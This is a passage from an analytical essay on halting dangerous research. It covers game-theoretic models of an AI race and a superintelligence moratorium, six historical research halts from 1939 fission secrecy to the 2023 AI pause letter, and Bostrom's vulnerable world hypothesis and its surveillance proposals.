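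Each person can also ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour of acting. If 19 equally competent laboratories have looked at the same organism and declined to release it, a twentieth that wants to release it has probably made a mistake. In one worked example, where the typical error in judging an act's value is one unit, each of two people should act only if the act seems to be worth more than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, but people can at least demand stronger evidence before acting when many others could have acted and haven't.

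People can also leave the decision to the group without changing their own opinions. They might obey an existing law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would vote in favour. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, since height is unrelated to optimism, although nobody would accept that rule.

Voting raises the question of who should vote. The laboratories able to make a dangerous organism are mostly those that thought it worth making, so a vote among them would favour going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, but do not settle the question.

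Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so the principle seems to count against his leak. This is a problem for Joy, who wanted scientists to expose forbidden research even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider vote might have supported the leak, and that independent thinking may have helped humanity when people were too deferential. They suspect that science no longer has that problem, because it now rewards originality and being first.

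The unilateralist's curse gives some support to the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway, since only one laboratory has to go ahead. But a scientist who acts on that argument may build something that no one else would have built.

### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people describe the competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Grace argues that this description may be wrong because it leaves out the chance that the winner destroys everyone.

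She starts with a simple arms race between two countries. A country loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a country that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then changes the game so that if either country builds, the weapons destroy everything and each country loses 10. In the final version, this happens only half the time when a country builds. The table gives the average result for country A.

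| | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys everyone | Building destroys everyone half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the ordinary arms race, A should build regardless of what B does. If building always destroys everyone, A should never build. If building has an even chance of destroying everyone, A should hold back if B does and build if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt, but neither wants to be the only one that stopped. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will do the same.

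Grace made the numbers up, and they treat extinction as no worse than being robbed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, allows it to be much worse. Suppose winning is worth *W*, catastrophe costs *D*, and superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If the rival is holding back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so it is better to hold back too when

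*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

A 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that leaders might see superintelligence as their only chance to escape ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more to them.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. The severity of a loss matters when a country is unsure what its rival will do, because a worse loss makes trusting the rival more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore call the competition a "trust dilemma". They add that a race would make war between great powers more likely and could undermine liberal democracy.

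Companies and governments are indeed racing to build AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can. Their hurry is not evidence that the horses contain treasure, or that AI will benefit whoever builds it first.

A country may even do better by being careful while its rival races. In one of Grace's models, the rival does no safety work, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each side's safety work also protects the other. The other country does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the rival's likely victory safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace doesn't consider the model very good, and racing is the better choice under other plausible numbers.

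Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND compared normal development with a faster, riskier kind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), *A* is the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second, *c* the cost of the extra danger to both countries, and *x* the chance that a country developing at the normal rate still beats one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

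(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second and *x* is 20%, the left side is 3, so both countries accelerate whenever the harm from the danger, *c*, is less than 3. If *x* is 40%, because cutting corners gains little time, the left side drops to 1. When *c* is larger than the left side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In a version where the countries choose again each round, the temptation to accelerate matters more when the technology is likely to arrive in the current round. An agreement might therefore be easier to reach early, although that is also when governments have the least evidence of danger.

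### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues made the most direct attempt to model a halt in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026). They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of them, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

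Suppose the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the rival has paused. A state that also pauses has a 50% chance of a safe win. In one of the main cases, a state that races instead has an 82% chance of winning, made up of a 70% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing raises its chance of a safe win by about 20 percentage points and its chance of catastrophe by 12, so racing is the better choice only if *C* is less than about 1.6.

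The full formulas also cover what a state should do if its rival races and what happens when one state is ahead. The table gives the values of *C* for each outcome.

| Stable outcome | States equally advanced | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
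| Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A big lead removes the need for trust and lets the leader be careful, but the follower then sees cutting corners as its only chance of winning. A halt is easier when there is less to gain by winning. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, equally advanced states would race only when *C* was below about 0.8.

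A government's *C* could fall below these thresholds, even though they look low for something that could kill everyone, because *C* depends on how leaders feel about defeat. In the winner-takes-all case, a safe loss is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse extinction would be than being dominated by the rival. A government that saw foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction would have a *C* close to zero and race.

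The model's assumptions about pausing also favor a moratorium. A state that pauses can still win, with an 18% chance of beating an equally advanced rival that races. If both pause, one of them still gets a superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. This is closer to very careful development than to a halt, and it assumes that waiting solves the safety problem. A state that actually stopped development would have more reason to fear a rival that continued than a pausing state does in the model.

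Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat each state as a single decision-maker, although elections and lobbying affect what governments do, and they expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder. They write that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but think it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this shows that researchers, voters and officials are worried, but it is weaker evidence of how American and Chinese leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Trump's stance at the United Nations suggests there is less room for a moratorium.

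In the model, both states also have the same *C*. If only one government takes the danger seriously, it may want a halt while its rival prefers to race. Inspections like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty can reassure a government that wants to stop but fears being cheated, but one that would rather race has to be persuaded of the danger first, or pressured into stopping.

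## What past halts on research achieved

Models of a race rest on guesses about how the players would behave, but we can also look at what happened when scientists and governments tried to stop work that frightened them. They have tried several times, and six of the best-known attempts range from a 1939 appeal for secrecy about nuclear fission to a 2023 letter about AI.

### Secrecy on nuclear fission, 1939–1940

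In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for five years. If each splitting atom released more neutrons, those could split more atoms, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep working but stop publishing. Under his plan, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately, and journals would hold papers without printing them so that nobody lost the credit.

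Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced the story together from the physicists' papers and from interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold back his results if the majority wanted it. By early April a rival group in Washington had promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts. The main people who had not joined were Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team in Paris.

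The French had several reasons to refuse a pact on secrecy, and Joliot-Curie's answer was "to publish now". Szilard had written in February that he would cable if anyone agreed on secrecy, and when no cable came for weeks, they assumed he had dropped the idea. The telegram that did arrive seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they feared losing the money for nuclear power if somebody else published first. They had also seen a news agency's mistaken report that Americans had already announced the main French discovery.

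A single refusal had ended the plan, and the team's next paper appeared on 22 April. It put the number of neutrons per fission at three to four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist to warn his government.

The war made physicists more willing to withhold their results. In the spring of 1940 a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists innocently published the first step on the same route. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the resulting outcry to persuade journal editors to send uranium papers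 to his committee before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring all their fission research, with no government involvement and well over a year before the United States entered the war.

The carbon result may have mattered most. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. German physicists relied on their own faulty measurements, ruled out carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurements, and the German army thought pure graphite too expensive anyway. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States was working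 on a bomb.

The censorship did nothing to halt the development of nuclear weapons. Szilard and Fermi used the withheld results to build the first reactor in 1942, and the secrecy helped their side build the bomb first.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Several signatories, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, were giving up their own experiments. Boyer and Cohen had developed the main technique a year earlier.

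The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. The pause lasted about seven months, or nearly two years counting to the NIH rules.

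No breach of the pause has come to light, but the NIH rules that followed it were broken at least once. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the clones and started again. By the end of the decade the NIH was relaxing the rules, because the experiments had shown no sign of the feared harm.

It helped that the leaders of a small field had called the pause themselves, that most of them depended on one funder, and that hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976.

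Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, object that the scientists framed the question themselves. On their account, the Asilomar meeting reached agreement partly by setting aside the release of engineered organisms into the environment, the deliberate misuse of the technique, and the ethics of altering human genes. All three issues later resurfaced. A few years after the meeting, scientists on a federal committee tried to end the ban on releases without an environmental assessment, and people are still fighting over genetically modified crops. A commentary that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2015 said more bluntly that scientists "want to control the terms of engagement".

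They are right about what the meeting left unsettled, but that is a weaker argument against the pause itself. The biologists could agree within days because they had asked a question they could answer, which was how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory. They might never have agreed if they had also had to settle the ethics of human genetics.

Still, lay people could have taken part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which is roughly what the experts had decided.

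### Biological weapons since 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield, nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped poorer countries.

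The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Almost every country has joined, and Joy took it as his model for relinquishment. But the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded their weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but began to understand the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist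 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Such inspections are difficult because the same fermenters can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

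Both sides of the argument about rivals can cite this case. The United States stopped while its main rival sped up, and it suffered no obvious military loss, since its nuclear weapons met the same need. A country with no such substitute might have suffered badly from the same decision. The convention also means that governments that want these weapons now have to hide and deny them, though this effect is harder to measure.

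### Work that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2012–2026

In 2011 two research teams, one Dutch and one American, reported making a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Jasanoff and colleagues point out that the Dutch work had gone through several rounds of scientific review in which reviewers essentially failed to ask whether anyone should do it. Leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and kept it up for a year.

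In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It did so after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause such work voluntarily. The pause interrupted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them.

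The pause ended in December 2017, when a government panel began reviewing risky proposals before the NIH funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful in its first few years, because the agencies that wanted to fund the work also decided which proposals to send it.

People still dispute whether anyone broke the pause. The NIH was funding experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, and decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover them. Critics think the agency interpreted its own rule too narrowly.

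A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities and other institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

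The replacement, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It goes much further than the 2014 pause:

- It covers any biological agent, where the pause covered three kinds of virus.
- It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent to spread or to evade a vaccine, if the consequences for society could be serious. Creating mirror organisms falls under the ban.
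- Work that might turn out that way has to go before a single independent review body, with a plan for changing the experiments so that it doesn't.
- Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

It is still unclear which research the policy covers. A result counts as a potential danger if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and a virologist studying how flu escapes vaccines could easily misjudge that likelihood. Oddly, the policy also calls for weighing the benefits of some research against its harms, even though it bans that research outright. Infection Control Today (2026) quoted a critic who asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

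The policy binds only institutions that receive federal funding. It encourages others to follow similar rules, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work would take a new law. It also does not cover most purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new biological agents. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 stays in force until agencies issue detailed guidance, which is due by January 2027, and the new reviews are in place.

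### Heritable human genome editing, 2015–2026

Crispr, a gene-editing tool that dates from 2012, made it realistic to change an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said in a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that it would be irresponsible for doctors to use the tool to make a baby until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. The summit's organisers encouraged laboratory research on embryos.

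The halt lasted three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. He was sentenced to three years in prison and fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Several American researchers had known of his plans but did not speak publicly. The summit statement had no legal force and relied on scientists' good faith, which *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* identifies as a lasting weakness.

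The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that same week, still thought trials were too risky. But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes them as adding that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. This was a strange time to start planning the end of the halt, and their statement moved the discussion from whether to edit children to how to do it.

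Some of the field's leading figures wanted stricter limits. In March 2019 Lander, Baylis and colleagues, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, called for a global moratorium on making gene-edited children until countries had agreed on a framework. They thought five years "might be appropriate", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of Crispr, did not sign. She worried that a moratorium might never end and would discourage open discussion.

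The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* answers that the proposed moratorium was explicitly temporary and would give people time for the discussion Doudna wanted. A reader asked what the word "moratorium" added, since earlier reports had already set nearly the same conditions. The reply was that a plain word deters people. No more births from edited embryos have come to light since, but China also made implanting such embryos a crime in 2021, and the threat of prison probably deters people more than the word does.

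The five years ended in 2024 without a global framework. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for ten more years, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They also wanted stronger national bans and no money or academic credit for anyone who went ahead. Many of their members develop treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies would hurt that business. This gives the organisations a commercial motive, but they may still be right about the risks.

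By July 2026 no country allowed the practice and 70 had laws against it, according to The Guardian (2026). In the United States, the halt depends on about 100 words that Congress attaches to a spending bill each year to stop the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

Companies are pushing against these limits. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that one start-up, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It has promised to work only in the United States, but others have discussed working in Honduras and the United Arab Emirates. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, a biotech founder said that, with enough money, edited embryos could probably be implanted abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three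 organisations think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

So far the halt has done patients little harm. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have a clinic screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, editing could benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year. The same founder concluded from this that the only real use is enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Nobody knows how to engineer a complex trait like intelligence, but if someone learns how, the halt will become much harder to maintain.

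The permitted research has continued. In 2026 a Columbia University team used a more precise method called base editing on embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American laboratories. Any such agreement was loose, because the 2015 statement allowed this kind of work and researchers in Oregon had already done some.

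The method is not ready for use. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, in which some cells carry different DNA from others. A clinic can't detect this reliably because it can safely test only a few cells from each embryo. But further research may eventually meet the safety condition. The halt would then depend only on "broad societal consensus", and nobody has settled how to tell when that exists.

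### The AI pause letter of 2023

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio and Musk.

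No company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched an AI company that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter.

The appeal had little chance of working in practice. It could not be enforced by withholding funding, publication or a licence, and any company that stopped would have had to trust its rivals to stop too. No one could be certain, before training a system, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4.

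The letter did prompt discussion. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, and in November governments met at Bletchley. Both might have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news. By 2026 some of the companies that had ignored the letter were calling for a slower pace.

### Comparing the six cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and historians could argue with several of them.

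| Case | Commercial and military value | Actors | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Very high | Few laboratories | Easy, since publication is public | Private circulation of papers | Fairly clear | Failed in 1939, held in America from mid-1940 |
| Recombinant DNA | High, but mostly still to come | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate | Weakened bacteria, safer experiments | Clear | Held until precautions replaced it |
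| Biological weapons | Limited for a nuclear power | A few large state programmes | Hard | Nuclear weapons | Clear on paper, blurred in the laboratory | The US stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Dangerous pathogen work | Low commercial, some military | Few laboratories | Easy for funded work, hard otherwise | Safer methods for some questions | Blurred | Held in part, for federal money only |
| Heritable genome editing | Low for medicine, perhaps high for enhancement | Any skilled team with a fertility clinic | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening | Clear | One known breach |
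| Large AI training runs | Very high | A handful of companies | Hard for outsiders in 2023 | Smaller or existing models | Blurred | Ignored |

Having few actors helped less than one might expect. Only two groups were doing the key fission experiments in early 1939, and only a handful of companies could train a system beyond GPT-4, yet appeals for restraint failed in both cases. High military value did not always prevent restraint. American physicists kept their fission results quiet once they believed that secrecy would help to defeat Hitler. This suggests that a shared enemy can motivate restraint when a general appeal to caution cannot, but that is of little help in getting rival powers to stop together.

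The halts that held best relied on someone with the authority to block the work. Breit worked through journal editors, the NIH used its grants, and Congress uses the drug regulator. Each halt tended to reach only as far as that authority, so private laboratories escaped the pathogen pause and embryo-editing companies look abroad. The 2023 letter had no such gatekeeper. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to create one by controlling AI chips.

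Six cases are too few to test which of the table's five features make a halt hold. Even if each feature could take only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Nobody can tell, for example, whether the DNA pause held because of its clear line, its single funder or the lack of money at stake.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because people remember halts that caused a public argument. Adding Grace's examples of technologies that societies quietly left alone would improve the record, and adding the forgotten appeals that nobody answered would make it worse. The cases are not independent either, since Berg led the 1974 letter, helped to organise the 2015 summit and signed the 2019 call. And a clean record may only mean that violations went undetected, as they did for years in the Soviet programme.

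Six cases can still refute a sweeping claim, since one counterexample is enough. The cases from 1940 and 1974 show that scientists sometimes hold back, and those from 1939, 2018 and 2023 show that voluntary appeals can fail.

It also matters how many breaches a halt can survive. He Jiankui's breach affected three children and their families, and the halt on edited babies carried on afterwards. A halt on something that could kill everyone might not get a second chance. One known breach in eleven years is far too little to estimate a rate from, but if the chance of a breach really were 1 in 11 each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be

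1 − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 61%.

A halt on superintelligence could work despite such odds only if anyone who broke it needed long enough to build a superintelligent system that others could find out and intervene.

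## Who may impose a halt, and what enforcing it costs in freedom

To enforce a halt, a government has to watch people to find out who is breaking it, and may have to use force to stop them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concluded that humanity might need much closer surveillance than any country has today, and a world authority able to overrule states, to survive some technologies.

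### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck more than care, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

In his main example, Bostrom supposes that nuclear bombs did not need rare materials, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have tried to work out the reason, and some would have succeeded. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have confiscated glass, raided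 homes and paid informers once cities were being destroyed.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
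- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

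A civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction, or by risking it | Nuclear arsenals that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
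| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A pathogen that a small team could make and release would be a Type 1 danger. Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

### Policing and world government

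Bostrom considers four remedies. The first is to stop inventing things, which he rejects as a general policy because permanent stagnation would ruin humanity's future. But he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

Another option is to change people's motives, but this would help little against Type 1 dangers. Suppose nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilisation, but the number is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges from 1 to 100,000. Halving the number of malicious people covers only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of one range, so it lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.3/5, or 6 percentage points.

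That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers can send police or a drone if the wearer seems to be preparing something forbidden. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

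Global governance would restrain states that stood to gain from a dangerous technology and states that refused to police their citizens. Bostrom thinks that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not accept even one country that put its citizens' privacy first. His argument does not require global governance to be democratic, since one dominant superpower could impose the rules.

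He also doubts that governments could wait until they saw a black ball before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, but a reliable system would take many years to build. He therefore discusses building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance. He mostly leaves aside the considerations it must be weighed against, and he does not say that such measures would be desirable overall.

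### Surveillance and tyranny

A government powerful enough to stop every mass murderer could also stop any rebel. Bostrom admits that a surveillance system on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Max More foresaw a smaller-scale version of this dystopia in Joy's proposal.

Bostrom's own definitions strengthen the objection. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently ruin humanity's future. A disaster that killed 15% of people probably would not, because the survivors could rebuild. Suppose universal surveillance lowered the chance of such a disaster by 10 percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 1 point. The surveillance would be worth having only if the tyranny were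 less than ten times as bad as the disaster. Someone who cares about the distant future as much as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste* would probably think it far more than ten times as bad.

He replies that designers could make the system work only with the consent of several independent parties and show officials no more than they needed. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in panic. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

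He is probably right about how people would behave in a panic. But a frightened government could also strip the safeguards from a surveillance system it had inherited, and would immediately have a working panopticon. Bostrom says further study is needed on whether such safeguards would hold in practice.

Watching individuals also does little to prevent dangers that come from states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Tighter control at home could therefore make a race between governments more dangerous.

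### Defences as an alternative

Later inventions can also make earlier ones less dangerous. Better vaccines, masks and air filters might let people survive an engineered pathogen without anyone having to wear a camera. Bostrom accepts that inventions can remove a vulnerability in this way.

One can also argue for inventing things faster. If a defence comes ten inventions after the weapon, doubling the pace of invention halves the dangerous period between them. A surveillance state that discouraged research might lengthen that period by delaying the defence.

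This works only if people survive until the defence is ready. Faster laboratory work may not shorten the time it takes to test the defence, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Some weapons may have no good defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them. For pathogens, it still makes sense to try defences before universal surveillance, because an air filter takes away nobody's freedom. The idea is harder to apply to superintelligence, because the most commonly proposed defence is another powerful AI.

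### Who decides what counts as a danger

Cremer and Kemp object both to these judgements and to the people making them. Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, so the criticism came partly from inside. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future usually matter most.

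Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. The field also depends heavily on a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp consider it "highly risky" to give such a small group privileged influence over humanity's fate.

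They use Bostrom's surveillance proposal as an example and describe it as a solution "some may find appealing and others appalling". They do not accept that it was only a thought experiment, because he published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk and on a popular podcast.

Bostrom can partly answer this charge. One need not be a transhumanist to want to prevent the deaths of more than a billion people, so his definition of devastation is less open to it than his definition of existential catastrophe. His argument also covers only the prevention of acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. AI research fits that description much less well than the release of a plague does, because many people want the research to continue, so a government that banned it would be going beyond what his argument supports.

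Cremer and Kemp do not argue for leaving developers unrestricted, however. They complain that Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research into safe AI but not moratoria or surveys of what citizens want, even though it treats AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century. They note that the field is more willing to stop dangerous biology than dangerous AI, and suspect that this is because AI is central to the future its members hope for. They propose letting a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking, which could well lead to a halt.

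### What inspectors would have to watch

At a panel in New York in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause on the largest AI training runs. Max Hodak, a fellow panelist who co-founded Neuralink and now runs another brain-implant company, immediately objected that a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

This exaggerates what Hendrycks proposed. Only a handful of companies can carry out the largest runs, and they use huge data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors could watch those sites and the supply of chips, as international inspectors watch nuclear plants, without watching the general public. This would still be intrusive for the companies and their staff.

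Biology is harder to watch because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with equipment that has many innocent uses. Bostrom suggests several measures that stop well short of the panopticon:

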